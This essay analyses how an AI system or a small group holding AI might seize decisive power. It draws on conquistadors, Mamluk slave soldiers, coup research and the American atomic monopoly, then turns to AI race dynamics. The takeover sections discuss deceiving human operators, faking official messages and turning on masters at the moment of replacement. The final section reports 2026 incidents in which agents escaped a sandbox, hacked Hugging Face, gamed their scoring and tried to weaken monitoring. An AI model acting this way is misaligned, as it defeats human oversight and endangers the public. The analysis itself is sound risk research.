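Whether the three successful conquests are surprising depends on how many expeditions tried. Suppose each expedition had an independent 10% chance of success. If only three had tried, all three would succeed just one time in 1,000. But if 30 had tried, we would expect three successes on average, and there would be a 59% chance of at least three.

An audience member at Kokotajlo's talk asked whether any would-be conquistadors had failed. Kokotajlo guessed that between six and twelve parties had wandered around the Americas, found little and died of starvation or something similar. He did not know the full answer for the rest of the world. Some of the better-known possible examples of failure are quite different from one another.

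| Expedition | What happened | A failed conquest? |
|---|---|---|
| Córdoba, Yucatán, 1517 | Maya fighters killed about half of his 110 men, and he died of his wounds | Doubtful, since he had too few men to conquer much |
| Grijalva, Gulf coast, 1518 | He traded for gold and went home | No, his orders were to explore and trade |
| Narváez, Mexico, 1520 | Cortés defeated him and took over his army | Only against other Spaniards |
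| Narváez, Florida, 1528 | About 300 men marched inland, and four eventually reached Mexico | Yes |
| De Soto, Florida and beyond, 1539–43 | He died, along with about half of his 600 or more men | Yes |
| Afonso, Aden, 1513 | His men's ladders broke during the assault on the walls, and he withdrew | Yes |

Afonso's failure to take Aden in 1513 left his plan incomplete, because the Portuguese wanted the city to close the Red Sea to their rivals' trade. He had also lost Goa in 1510 before retaking it that year. His record looks like that of a strong but fallible commander who won more often than he lost.

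The strength of the evidence depends on how many expeditions failed. As a rough calculation, suppose an expedition had a 10% chance of success if luck was the main explanation and a 50% chance if the conquistadors had a real advantage. Three successes with no failures would then favour a real advantage by 125 to 1. Adding the three clear failures in the table reduces this to about 21 to 1. With seven failures it is about 2 to 1, and with nine the evidence begins to favour luck. Kokotajlo guesses that six to twelve parties failed, which is roughly the range in which the answer changes.

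However, most of those parties never found an empire to attack, so they are weak evidence on whether a small force could seize one. Hernando de Soto's expedition is the most informative case. He had been one of Pizarro's captains in Peru, and he landed in Florida with more than three times as many men as Pizarro had in Peru. He had the experience and technology that Kokotajlo credits for the conquest of Peru, but he found many separate chiefdoms and no emperor whose capture would have given him control of the rest.

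Luck alone therefore seems a poor explanation for the conquests of Mexico and Peru. The Spaniards' advantages worked far better against large, centralised states with many internal enemies than elsewhere. But sea power did not guarantee success against large states. Chinese fleets drove the Portuguese from the southern coast of China in the early 1520s.

Kokotajlo predicted from Cortés and Pizarro that similar stories would exist elsewhere at about the same time, and found his third case, Afonso, after about twenty minutes of searching. This method is better than choosing three famous names, because the prediction could have failed. But he was searching for a conqueror, and such a search turns up successes even where failures are far more common.

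The problem is worse in longer lists. *Precedents for the Unprecedented*, an essay written, according to its introduction, with extensive help from AI, adds the Normans in England, the Manchus in China, the East India Company and the Bolsheviks, among others. It collects cases in which a pattern has already caused harm, so it leaves out failures. Less than three weeks before the Normans won at Hastings in 1066, the English destroyed a Norwegian army that had also invaded. In July 1917, about three months before the Bolsheviks took power in Petrograd, an armed rising by their supporters collapsed there and Lenin fled the city. Someone who reads only about the successes will think such attempts were more reliable than they were.

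### Soldiers who belonged to the state

The conquistadors came from outside the states they seized. An AI system that seized power would more likely do so from within an organisation that had built or bought it, which is closer to what happened in medieval Egypt.

From the ninth century, Muslim rulers bought boys from abroad, trained them for years as soldiers, converted them to Islam and freed them. These men were called Mamluks, from a word meaning "owned". Since they had no family or tribe in the country, their master expected them to be loyal to him alone. Two rules limited their power. A Mamluk's sons were born free and so could not become Mamluks, and his land went back to the state when he died.

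Al-Salih Ayyub, the sultan of Egypt, distrusted his relatives and bought about a thousand of these boys, housing them on an island in the Nile. He died in 1249, during an invasion by Louis IX of France. His widow, Shajar al-Durr, concealed the death and ran the state with his senior commanders while the Mamluks fought the crusaders. The sultan's son Turanshah arrived early the next year, and that spring the army captured the French king. Turanshah then threatened to purge the leading Mamluks, and they killed him in May 1250. They put Shajar al-Durr on the throne, then added a child from the old dynasty for appearances, while their own commanders took control.

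Much of this was accidental. The sultan died in the middle of a war, when his soldiers were indispensable, and his death left nobody firmly in charge of them. His heir, who might have kept his throne with more tact, threatened them before he had another army to rely on.

Similar events had happened before, however, and they happened again:

- In 861 Turkish guards in Iraq killed the caliph al-Mutawakkil after he moved against one of their generals. Over the next nine years they made and unmade caliphs, and three more died violently.
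- In 1206 an assassin killed Muhammad of Ghor, who had no son, and his slave general Aibak took power in northern India.
- In 1622 the Janissaries, an Ottoman corps that had begun as slave soldiers, deposed the sultan Osman II because they believed he planned to replace them. He was killed soon afterwards.
- In 1826 Sultan Mahmud II did form a new force to replace them. When the Janissaries rebelled, he turned artillery on their barracks and abolished the corps.

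A master's death or a threat to the soldiers' position triggered the seizures. Every ruler dies, and most armies need reform at some point, so a state that depended on such soldiers would keep facing these triggers. The particular trigger was accidental, but the state remained vulnerable for as long as it depended on them.

Soldiers did not always take over states that remained vulnerable to them. The Janissaries removed several sultans but always replaced them with another member of the Ottoman family, and in 1826 the sultan crushed them. The cases listed here are also all crises, which makes slave soldiers look less reliable than they were. Saladin's dynasty used Mamluks for about eighty years before they overthrew it.

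Once in power, the Mamluks controlled the purchase and training of new recruits, so they could keep replenishing their own ranks. They ruled Egypt for 267 years under 47 sultans, who reigned for less than six years each on average. Accidents and murders often changed which Mamluk ruled, but the group stayed in power throughout.

### Why coups are hard to predict

For modern coups we have better evidence than selected stories, because political scientists have counted the failures too. In *Global Instances of Coups from 1950 to 2010*, Jonathan Powell and Clayton Thyne (2011) recorded 457 attempts by soldiers or other members of the state elite to remove a head of government illegally. In 227 of these, just under half, the plotters held power for at least seven days, which Powell and Thyne counted as success.

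This rate is surprisingly high for something so dangerous, but it covers only plots that reached open action. Plotters choose their moment, and many presumably give up or are imprisoned before they act. The fact that half of all attempts succeed is therefore weak evidence of how likely a coup is in a given country and year.

In *Seizing Power* (2014), Naunihal Singh explains why the outcomes of coups are so uncertain, using interviews with coup participants in Ghana and data on 471 attempts worldwide. He thinks coups are mostly coordination games, rather than battles won by the stronger side or elections won by the more popular one. Officers usually want to avoid fighting one another and to end up on the winning side, so each tries to do what the others will do. If they all expect a coup to succeed, they support it and it succeeds.

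This is why plotters rush to the radio station. A confident broadcast lets every officer hear that the coup has won and know that the others have heard it too. In May 1979 a junior air force officer, Jerry Rawlings, led a failed mutiny in Ghana. On 4 June, less than three weeks later, soldiers freed him from custody and took him to the radio station, and the government fell. Senior officers do best in Singh's data, partly because they can shape expectations through the normal chain of command. But the Soviet plotters of August 1991, who included the defence minister and the head of the KGB, hesitated while Boris Yeltsin rallied resistance in public, and their attempt collapsed within three days.

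A model of riots by the sociologist Mark Granovetter, adapted here to coups, shows how chance can matter. In a hypothetical army with 100 commanders, the first will rebel alone, the second will join once one person has rebelled, the third once two have, and so on, until all 100 have rebelled. If the second commander is replaced by someone slightly more cautious, who waits until two others have moved, the first rebels alone and nobody follows. The two armies are almost identical, and a survey of their officers' opinions would not reveal which government was about to fall.

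A convincing broadcast could make the chain unnecessary, because every commander would then expect the rest to join. The model may also explain why both luck and pattern appear in the record. Unpopular governments and ambitious officers repeatedly make coups possible, while small differences in timing and nerve can decide whether a given coup succeeds.

### From conquistadors and Mamluks to AI

Kokotajlo suggests that humans with AI advisers might defeat humans without them, and that the advisers might turn out to be the real rulers by the end, so an AI takeover would not have to be a war between humans and robots. Better software for drones, missile defence, hacking and propaganda might be enough to win without fantastic weapons, just as horses and steel were enough when the Spaniards combined them with local allies. One AI system could also gain power in a world full of other AI systems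 if it was somewhat better than they were.

The history supports part of this. A faction can seize power while weaker than everyone else combined if it can turn other people's power to its own use. If the conquest of the Incas is a guide, the danger is greatest where many people obey one central authority, as they would under a government that ran its army and offices on a single AI system. The Mamluk case also suggests that years of loyal service are weak evidence of what soldiers will do when their master dies or tries to replace them. AI developers replace their models far more often than sultans reformed their armies. If a system came to care about its own survival or position, it would routinely face replacement, as the Mamluks sometimes did, perhaps while helping to train its successor.

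Singh's theory applies less directly to AI. Officers have to guess what the others will do, but copies of one AI model would probably all act alike, so a radio broadcast would matter only for the humans. But an AI that could fake convincing messages from generals or ministers might exploit the officers' uncertainty without commanding any soldiers.

The conquistadors' advantage in experience may not transfer to AI. Atahualpa had never heard of Cortés, whereas people build AI systems, study them and can test them many times before relying on them. News of a seizure in one country would reach every other government within minutes. Kokotajlo thinks that superior intelligence might make up for inexperience, and an AI trained on a large part of human writing would know far more about us than Cortés knew about Mexico. But he offers no historical case in which intelligence alone made up for inexperience,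 since his conquerors and their enemies were all human.

Cortés's men could also live off the land and recruit people who already wanted the Aztecs gone. An AI system needs electricity, chips and data centres, and for now people run all of these. It would have to keep those people cooperative, deceived or afraid until machines could do their work.

The scale is different too, because Cortés, Pizarro and the Mamluks each took over one state or empire and still had powerful rivals. Cortés's king was at war with France during the siege of Tenochtitlan, and the silver of Mexico and Peru never gave Spain control of Europe. A small AI faction could reach a position that nobody could check only if it repeated its first success against opponents who had watched it, or gained so much from that success that those opponents could no longer resist.

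## How a small lead or a delay could decide who gains power

An AI company that is a few months ahead of its rivals today gains customers and publicity, but it can't dominate anyone. Some writers think a lead of the same length could later give a company a decisive strategic advantage, because AI would be improving so fast that rivals a few months behind would have far weaker systems. Whether they are right depends on how capability grows, how quickly the leader could use its advantage, and whether rivals could copy it or join forces against it.

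### The same three months under two kinds of growth

Suppose two AI projects follow the same path, one three months behind the other. If capability doubles every four months, the leader is always 2^(3/4), or about 1.7, times as capable as the follower. If that advantage isn't enough for the leader to dominate its rival now, continued growth at this rate gives no reason to expect that it will be enough later.

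Growth could also speed up, because more capable AI can do more of the research that improves AI. In a simple model, capability equals 1 divided by the time left until a date when capability would become infinite. Capability doubles as the time left falls from twelve months to six, again from six to three, and again from three to one and a half, so each doubling takes half as long as the last. The follower's date is three months after the leader's.

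| Leader's time remaining | Follower's time remaining | Ratio when growth speeds up | Ratio when capability doubles every four months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 15 months | 1.25 | 1.7 |
| 3 months | 6 months | 2 | 1.7 |
| 1 month | 4 months | 4 | 1.7 |
| 3 days | 3.1 months | 31 | 1.7 |

The follower is three months behind in every row, so the lead could be about to become enormous even if the lag in months has stayed the same for years.

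A delay can also change which project wins. If an accident held up the leader for four months, the follower would be one month ahead and would then pull away. Under steady exponential growth, the two projects would also change places, but the new leader would be only about 1.2 times as capable as its rival.

Real growth has to level off, since infinite capability is impossible. Chips and electricity are scarce, experiments take time to run, and every task needs some minimum amount of computation, however good the software is. Suppose growth stops at the level the leader reaches with one month remaining. The leader is then four times as capable as the follower, but the follower reaches the same ceiling three months later. The leader is at least twice as capable as the follower for only four months. If the ceiling were at the level reached with three months remaining, the ratio would never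 exceed two. Such a brief lead decides who holds power only if the leader can use it before it disappears.

### Whether AI could speed up its own development

The most discussed route to accelerating growth is software, because building chip factories and power stations takes years. If AI systems did all the research on AI software with a fixed stock of chips, the pace of growth would depend on r, the number of times AI's research ability doubles each time the total research done so far doubles. If r is above 1, each doubling of ability takes less time than the last. If r is 1, growth is exponential, and if r is below 1, each doubling takes longer.

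Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson (2025) argue in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* that the available data make an r above 1 quite plausible. In a follow-up for Forethought the same year, Davidson and Tom Houlden estimated about a 60% chance that full automation would compress more than three years of AI progress into less than one, and about a 20% chance that it would compress more than ten years into less than one. These estimates rest partly on their guesses about quantities that nobody has measured. If progress became three times as fast, a four-month lead would be worth a year of progress at the current rate, which would be a large advantage but much smaller than the ones in the last rows of the table.

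The main doubt is whether AI researchers would have enough computing power for their experiments. Researchers have to test ideas by training models, and a million AI researchers sharing the same chips might spend most of their time waiting. Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu (2025) studied this in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, using data from four AI companies. In one version of their analysis, extra researchers could make up for a shortage of computing power, but they could not in a version that accounted for the need for experiments to grow along with the largest models. The data did not show which version was right.

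It is also hard to tell whether AI is already speeding up AI research. In early 2025 METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, ran a trial with 16 experienced software developers. They took 19% longer on tasks when they were allowed to use AI, yet afterwards they believed it had made them about 20% faster. AI has improved so much since then that the 19% figure is a poor guide to the effect of current tools, but the trial still gives good reason to distrust developers' impressions of their own speed.

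Test scores roughly show how fast AI is improving overall. The research organisation Epoch AI combines the results of more than 50 tests into its Epoch Capabilities Index. The best score on the index rose by about 10 points a year between GPT-4 in March 2023 and GPT-5 in August 2025, then by about 13 points a year until GPT-5.5 Pro in April 2026. The faster rise could mean that AI had begun to speed up research, but companies were also spending far more on chips, which could have the same effect.

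### A decisive lead without an explosion

A lead might become decisive even if AI advances gradually and in many places at once. In *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, Kokotajlo (2019) accepted for the sake of argument AI researcher Paul Christiano's forecast that the future would be like the Industrial Revolution but 10 to 100 times faster. Kokotajlo still put the chance that a single project could gain a decisive strategic advantage at 30% or more.

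Kokotajlo first applied chess ratings to warfare. A chess player with a 400-point advantage wins about 90% of the time, and he guessed that Germany in 1939 had about that advantage over the entire world of 1910. He also guessed that several times in the past 300 years, the strongest country could have conquered the world of 30 years earlier. No country ever got 30 years ahead of its contemporaries, but if history ran 10 to 100 times faster, a lead of 0.3 to 3 years would give the same advantage.

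Critics reply that one project can't innovate faster than the rest of the world combined. Kokotajlo thinks it wouldn't have to if it kept some discoveries secret. Suppose ten projects each publish half of what they discover. The leader makes 12 discoveries a year and each of the others makes 10. Everyone can use the 51 published discoveries. The leader also has 6 secret ones and each rival has 5, so the leader's lead over each rival grows by one discovery a year, even though the rest of the world makes 90 discoveries and the leader makes only 12.

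One extra discovery a year is a tiny advantage when every project shares 51. It becomes large only if having more discoveries helps a project make new ones faster. Kokotajlo expects this feedback, but people who doubt an intelligence explosion think it will be weak.

A leading project would also have to keep its secrets. Kokotajlo expects spies, leakers and impatient investors to move at roughly their present speed even if research becomes 10 to 100 times faster. DeepMind had lost money for years without its parent company closing it, so he thought a leading project could survive for perhaps five years without selling its best work. Britain failed to keep its early industrial technology at home because entrepreneurs and spies smuggled out the plans, but he thinks secrets leak much more from a whole economy than from a single project.

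The comparison with 1939 is weakened by its assumption that Germany arrives in 1910 with its tanks and aircraft already built and its soldiers trained. An AI project the equivalent of 30 years ahead in research might have only the designs. It would still need factories, or some way to win without them, and its rivals could catch up while it was building. Kokotajlo described his case as an argument by analogy and was not very confident in it.

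### Time to attack and time to defend

In their draft paper *The Polarity Problem*, the philosophers Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein set out more exactly how a lead could turn into control. They imagine two AI systems that seek power. The first wants to disable the second before it becomes a threat, and the second wants to prepare a defence before the attack comes. The first ends up without a rival if

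attack time < lag + defence time

The lag is how far the second system is behind the first. The time each system takes to develop, from its creation until it can start preparing, does not affect the result if it is the same for both.

The same inequality could describe two companies or governments. Suppose a leader is three months ahead and needs four months to prepare an attack, while its rival needs two months to prepare a defence. The attack comes one month before the defence is ready. If a setback delayed the leader by six weeks, the defence would be ready two weeks before the attack.

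The setback would not always matter. If the attack took a year to prepare, the rival would be safe either way, and if it took a week, even the reduced lead would be more than enough. A short delay decides the outcome only when the lead is close to the time needed to prepare the attack. Fast progress could therefore make a small lead matter. If better AI shortened the preparation from four years to four months and the rival was still three months behind, the lead would go from one-sixteenth of the preparation time to three-quarters of it.

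The chance of a single winner depends heavily on the length of the lag and the time needed for attack and defence. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein show that someone fairly confident that the lag will last months, and that attack and defence will take only days, should put that chance at 92% or more. In another of their examples, the lag averages 15 units of time, attack 30 and defence 3, and the chance falls to about 0.3%. They think the first kind of case is more likely, partly because research on cyberattacks suggests that attackers have the advantage when both sides invest little. With larger investments, the advantage may pass to the defender, who can find and repair most of the weaknesses.

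More rivals make domination harder, since the leader has to disable all of them in time. If it has an independent 80% chance of beating each one, its chance of beating them all is 41% with four rivals and 11% with ten. Uncertainty about who is ahead also favours defence, because a system that attacks when it is actually in second place may find that its rival has already struck.

### Who is ahead, and for how long

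AI companies are often unsure who is ahead, because the lead keeps changing. GPT-4 topped Epoch AI's index for 352 days. Epoch AI counts 17 more models that took first place from February 2024 to June 2026. They held it for a median of about seven weeks, and none held it for 100 days.

These figures overstate how often power could change hands. OpenAI's o1-mini held first place for 96 days, and then o1, another OpenAI model, held it for 98, so the company led for more than six months straight. Globaia, a website that charts Epoch's data, counts only 12 changes between companies since GPT-4, about one every three or four months. Some of the leads are also too small to mean much. When OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro overtook Google's Gemini 3 Pro in December 2025, it scored 1.3 points more, but the uncertainty range for each score spans more than nine points.

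The lead was still changing in November 2026, when Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 passed Google's Gemini 4 Carbon on a different index, run by Artificial Analysis (2026), according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*. Artificial Analysis ranked OpenAI second after the company released GPT-6.2 Astra. Public rankings may not show the most important lead, since a company can choose not to release its best model.

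Leadership among countries has been far more stable. According to Epoch AI, American companies have built every model that has topped its index since 2023, and Chinese models have trailed by 4 to 14 months, with an average of seven.

Most of the strongest open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are Chinese. Epoch AI found that the best of them were four months behind the leading closed models on average between January and May 2026, or six months on a stricter test. Reports from late 2026 differ on whether the gap is growing:

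- Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* reports an estimate of 4.4 months that Mozilla, the maker of Firefox, published in September. Mozilla campaigns for open models.
- Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* warns that a gap of three to six months could grow to as much as nine. The United States has made it harder for Chinese companies to rent advanced chips abroad, and American developers are making their models harder to copy.
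- HeadTopics' *中国企業主導のオープンソースAI、プロプライエタリ型と性能差は？* describes tracking by the engineer Sebastian Raschka up to 3 December, in which open-weight models were mostly two to six months behind on the day they came out. The best of them, Kimi K3.1 Pro, matched a closed model released 64 days earlier.

Part of the disagreement comes from the choice of tests. Artificial Analysis had recently added some on which Chinese models do worse, and Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 47 on its index against 65 for Claude Fable 5.2. Raschka uses a fixed older index, on which Kimi scored 337 and Claude 368. Developers' claims also cause confusion. The Chinese company Z.ai said that its GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, ranked between two American models from that April and May in coding ability. CAISI, a US government body that tests AI models, judged GLM-5.2 similar in overall ability to an American model from the previous December.

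We can compare these leads with the 30 years of industrial progress that Kokotajlo thinks would be decisive.

| Lead | Worth at 10 times the speed | Worth at 100 times the speed | Speed needed to equal 30 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven weeks (median for a leading model) | 1.3 years | 13 years | About 220 times |
| Four months (open-weight models) | 3.3 years | 33 years | 90 times |
| Seven months (Chinese models) | 5.8 years | 58 years | About 50 times |

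By this estimate, a typical lead of one American model over the next would not be decisive even at the top of Christiano's range, though the American lead over China might be. The 30-year figure is itself a guess. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, has written that democracies can slow down only by as much as they lead. In response, Qian asked people in Washington how far ahead of China would be far enough, and got no clear answer, as she describes in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*. If nobody can say when a lead is large enough, officials will always have a reason to want a larger one.

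### Who would lead on the day it mattered

Suppose there is a threshold, such as AI that can do all AI research, and the first company to cross it gains a lasting advantage. If the lead keeps changing as it has since 2024, which company crosses first will depend heavily on luck. A failed training run or a postponed release that delayed the leader by three months could easily let another company cross first.

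The same delay would be much less likely to put another country ahead. Since 2023, the American lead over China has been four months at its narrowest, and a delay at one American company would usually benefit another American company. China would benefit if all the American companies paused for a long time, or if its own AI suddenly improved.

Past changes in which company leads may also be a poor guide to what happens once research is automated. If automated research needs enormous numbers of chips, the company with the most chips could get far ahead and stay there. Luck would then have mattered earlier, when companies decided how much to invest.

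Timing also determines who is in government when the threshold arrives. The current American presidential term ends on 20 January 2029. Suppose the threshold is equally likely to arrive at any time from the start of 2027 to the end of 2032. The chance that it arrives before the term ends is then 34%. A six-month delay would move it past that date in only about 8% of cases, but would typically span at least one change of leading company. Because a president's term is much longer than a model's time in first place, most delays would affect only which company leads.

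The 8% is an average over the whole period. If the threshold were due in November 2028, a three-month delay would almost certainly put it under the next president. If the party in office lost that month's election, the outgoing government would still have about eleven weeks in power, which is longer than most AI models have held the lead. A government that expected to leave office might also hurry to finish a project, so the election date could affect when the threshold is reached.

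Elections matter most if a president can direct a company's AI systems, or if the next president would make very different choices. If every plausible winner would behave similarly, an election matters less to whether anyone gains unchecked power. China has no competitive national elections, but its Communist Party is due to hold a congress in 2027 that could also change or confirm the party's leadership.

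### When only the United States had the bomb

The best-known test of whether a technological lead lets a country dominate its rivals is the American monopoly on the atomic bomb. The United States tested the first one in July 1945, and the Soviet Union tested its own in August 1949. For those four years only the United States had the most powerful weapon ever built, but it did not dominate the Soviet Union. Communists took power in Czechoslovakia in February 1948 with Soviet support, and that June the Soviet Union blockaded West Berlin. The United States and its allies responded by flying in food and coal.

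One reason was that the United States had very few bombs. It had about nine in mid-1946, 13 a year later and 50 in mid-1948. None was ready to use, and assembling one took 39 men more than two days. In May 1949 a committee of officers under General Hubert Harmon assessed a plan to drop 133 bombs on 70 Soviet cities. The committee expected the attack to kill up to 2.7 million people and destroy 30 to 40% of Soviet industrial capacity, but not to make the Soviet Union surrender. Meanwhile the Soviet army might have overrun much of western Europe.

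In terms of the inequality above, the United States was four years ahead but needed more than four years to prepare an attack that would have disabled its rival. The case is also consistent with Kokotajlo's argument, since four years is far less than 30.

The American government also lacked the will to dominate. The philosopher Bertrand Russell suggested threatening the Soviet Union with war unless it accepted international control of atomic weapons. The United States proposed such control at the United Nations in 1946, but did not go to war when the Soviet Union refused. Even a government with a decisive strategic advantage might choose not to use it.

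A longer American nuclear monopoly might have turned out differently. In 1949 the CIA thought the Soviet Union would most probably get the bomb in mid-1953. By the end of 1953 the United States had more than a thousand nuclear weapons and had tested a hydrogen device. Spies, including the physicist Klaus Fuchs, had given the Soviet Union the American design, which historians often estimate saved it one or two years. Without them, the monopoly might have lasted until 1950 or 1951, when the United States had several hundred bombs. It is hard to say whether that would have been enough to change the outcome, but the lead was quickly becoming more valuable when it ended.

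AI could shorten the slowest step, which is production. The United States had to produce plutonium and enriched uranium for each new bomb, but a company can copy software in minutes and run it on any suitable chips it controls. An attack on computer networks might therefore be ready very soon after the AI that designed it. An attack that needed robots, drones or new weapons would still have to wait until factories built them. The nuclear case is therefore better evidence against rapid military conquest than against a rapid takeover through hacking or deception.

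### Theft, copying and alliances

Rivals can also shorten a lead by stealing the leader's trained model instead of repeating the research. In the example of accelerating growth, a follower that did this with one month remaining would go from a quarter of the leader's capability to matching it overnight. Theft becomes more valuable as the lead grows, so the leader should expect more attempts to steal its secrets. This makes Kokotajlo's expectation that spying will not speed up much seem doubtful, as does AI's ability to help with hacking.

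Companies can also copy rivals without breaking in, though more slowly. In distillation, a developer trains its own model on the answers of a better one. Hindustan Times' *America’s AI labs are under threat from cheap Chinese rivals* reports complaints that Chinese companies do this with American models, and Tom's Hardware reports that several of these companies deny relying on it. Ideas also spread between companies through research papers and employees who change jobs. Together, these routes probably help explain why the followers have stayed only months behind.

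But a developer can distil only from a model whose answers it can see. PYMNTS reports that OpenAI let only approved security customers use GPT-6 Cyber, which had found 81 previously unknown serious flaws in the Firefox browser. If the leading companies stopped selling their best systems and used them only for their own research, as Kokotajlo imagines, outsiders could no longer distil from those systems and would find it harder to tell how far behind they were.

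A copied model also needs chips to run on. According to Tom's Hardware, Huawei's upcoming Ascend 950DT can do 2 quadrillion low-precision operations a second, compared with 50 quadrillion for Nvidia's Rubin. A country that stole a leading model might therefore have an equally capable model but run far fewer copies of it, and so do less research.

Finally, weaker countries can unite against the strongest. Kokotajlo thinks a coalition would find it harder to share AI research than to restrict trade, because progress in AI depends more on a few talented people talking face to face. He adds that a successful coalition would be another project that could gain a decisive advantage. But a coalition could prevent domination without winning the race. Its members could refuse to sell the leader chips or the machines that make them, sabotage its data centres, or threaten nuclear retaliation. Better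 AI would not prevent that retaliation unless it could disable the weapons first.

Countries do not always unite against the strongest, however. In April 1949, while the United States was still the only nuclear power, Canada and ten European countries formed NATO with it because they feared the Soviet Union more. An AI leader that seemed friendly could similarly attract allies that might otherwise have tried to stop it. If it seemed threatening, its rivals might attack while they were still strong enough, even if it had no plans to dominate them.

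## Whether accidents and warnings change the course of AI development

Rivals, voters and governments can act against a dangerous AI project only if they notice the danger, and they often notice it only after an accident. In July 2026, AI agents built by OpenAI got out of a test and broke into another company's computers. In the following months, OpenAI paused training, AI became an issue in the American elections, and the United States and China agreed to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents. Some of this would probably have happened without the breach, and most of the changes the breach did cause are voluntary and easy to reverse.

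### How a disaster changes policy

The political scientist John Kingdon introduced the term "focusing event" in 1984 for a crisis, disaster or powerful symbol that draws officials' attention to a problem. *During Disaster* (DeLeo, Taylor and colleagues, 2021) explains that Kingdon divided policymaking into three streams: problems (the issues competing for attention), policies (proposed solutions) and politics (interest groups, the national mood and the balance of parties). A new policy becomes possible when somebody connects all three.

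A disaster can expose a problem, but changing policy also requires a proposal that is ready to use. The strongest proposals are thoroughly thought out and easy to implement, according to Brookings' *From agenda setting to policy adoption* (2026). Developing one usually takes longer than public attention lasts. A politician or campaigner then has to use their time and reputation to get the proposal passed before people lose interest.

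Thomas Birkland made Kingdon's idea easier to test by defining "potential focusing events". These events are sudden, fairly rare, and either harmful or a sign of harm to come. The harm falls on a particular place or group, and the public and policymakers learn of the event at almost the same time. He calls them "potential" because nobody can tell beforehand how much attention an event will get.

In March 1989 the tanker *Exxon Valdez* spilled oil off Alaska, and the public reaction broke a long deadlock in Congress. The Oil Pollution Act followed in August 1990. School shootings also attract enormous attention but seldom change American policy, because each side fills the debate with its own account of the problem. DeLeo and colleagues also cite research suggesting that one event is seldom enough to change policy, and that opportunities for change come as experience of a problem accumulates.

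If Kingdon is right, an accident mostly helps determine which existing proposals are adopted. Its date may be luck, but the proposals reflect years of earlier work. AI policy already has some small examples. *Bridging the Gap* (2021) credits well-publicised incidents with helping to bring about narrow rules, such as a Californian law that makes bots identify themselves.

### The breach of Hugging Face

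According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the company was testing the hacking skills of several models with reduced safeguards. The main one was a highly capable, unreleased research model. The models got around the controls meant to keep them off the internet and broke into parts of OpenAI's research systems and those of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models.

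METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes how OpenAI let three outside investigators work at its offices for a total of six days. Greenblatt (2026), in a summary with the same title, writes that about 1,200 agents in separate test environments had used an unapproved message board. The agents found a way to cheat on the test within four hours, then worked together for days to get the scoring system to accept it.

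The agents seem mainly to have been pursuing a high score, so the breach is weak evidence about AI that seeks political power. It is stronger evidence that a leading company could lose track of its own systems for days.

The Hugging Face breach was also less of a freak accident than it first appeared. CyberScoop's *OpenAI: Agent behavior that led to Hugging Face intrusion formed in May* reports OpenAI's finding that the behaviour had emerged more than two months earlier. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company had missed or failed to act on several warning signs. If OpenAI had stopped this breach without fixing the underlying problem, a similar one might well have followed soon.

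How soon another incident would get the public's attention depends on how serious it has to be. If serious enough incidents come at random, once every two months on average, the chance of at least one between the July breach and the American elections on 3 November is 84%. If they average only one a year, the chance is 27%, and preventing the breach would probably have kept the subject out of the campaign.

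Smaller incidents continued. *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes disclosures by Anthropic, Google and OpenAI that their models had broken into or probed outside systems, including government websites in OpenAI's case. On 20 October OpenAI reported that agents doing internal coding work had tried to deceive staff and weaken the company's monitoring.

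### What the companies and governments did

OpenAI disclosed its role in the breach on 21 July, in a statement with Hugging Face (OpenAI, 2026). In August it said it had paused some of its training for two weeks. The larger reaction came in September, after the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and accused both companies of "gambling with our lives".

Calls to slow down included an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", and an essay by Dario Amodei. He asked the industry to improve its models' capabilities more slowly, and promised to give outside evaluators access to Anthropic's systems from inside the company. Sam Altman agreed the same day and said OpenAI would match the promise. On 25 September OpenAI paused training of its most capable models, and three days later it announced it would not release its newest model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because of safety concerns.

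On 29 September, President Trump signed an accord with the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Nvidia, although he had called warnings about AI safety a "hoax" earlier that month. Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) lists the accord's four layers: internal controls during training and use, staff who check that those controls work, outside auditors, and an independent committee of each company's board. Nobody can enforce the accord, though Trump called it "morally binding".

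The accord could suggest that incidents had changed the president's mind, but it also gave him a response that required no new law and that he could cite whenever Congress proposed one.

On 25 and 26 September, the United States and China announced a dialogue on AI risks and their channel for warning each other about incidents, but neither agreed to limit what it builds. Both governments' statements, quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), refer to the "next exchange" in the dialogue, which suggests that officials had already begun talking. Before the two presidents met again in November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that the talks should also cover how to test advanced models and keep human judgement in control, according to *Trump's Treasury Secretary* in Mint.

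### Which responses the breach could have caused

Several of the measures that people later connected with the Hugging Face incident came at least partly before it, so the breach can't fully explain them.

| Measure | What existed already | What happened later |
|---|---|---|
| Illinois's AI audit law | The governor signed it on 6 July, before the breach | The breach could affect only how officials apply it |
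| Federal Trade Commission inquiry | It reportedly began before OpenAI disclosed its role | In October the commission demanded documents about AI incidents |
| California's laws on AI evaluators and auditors | Legislators had introduced both bills in 2025 | The governor signed them on 9 September |
| FRONTIER Act in Congress | It grew out of a draft from June | In November one of its authors was adding wider incident reporting |
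| Anthropic's draft federal bill | It follows a framework that the company published in June | The company circulated it in October |

The dates also don't show how much the breach helped. Without it, California's governor might have vetoed the two bills, and the trade commission might have dropped its inquiry. In each case the breach could have sped up or expanded an effort already under way, as Kingdon's theory predicts.

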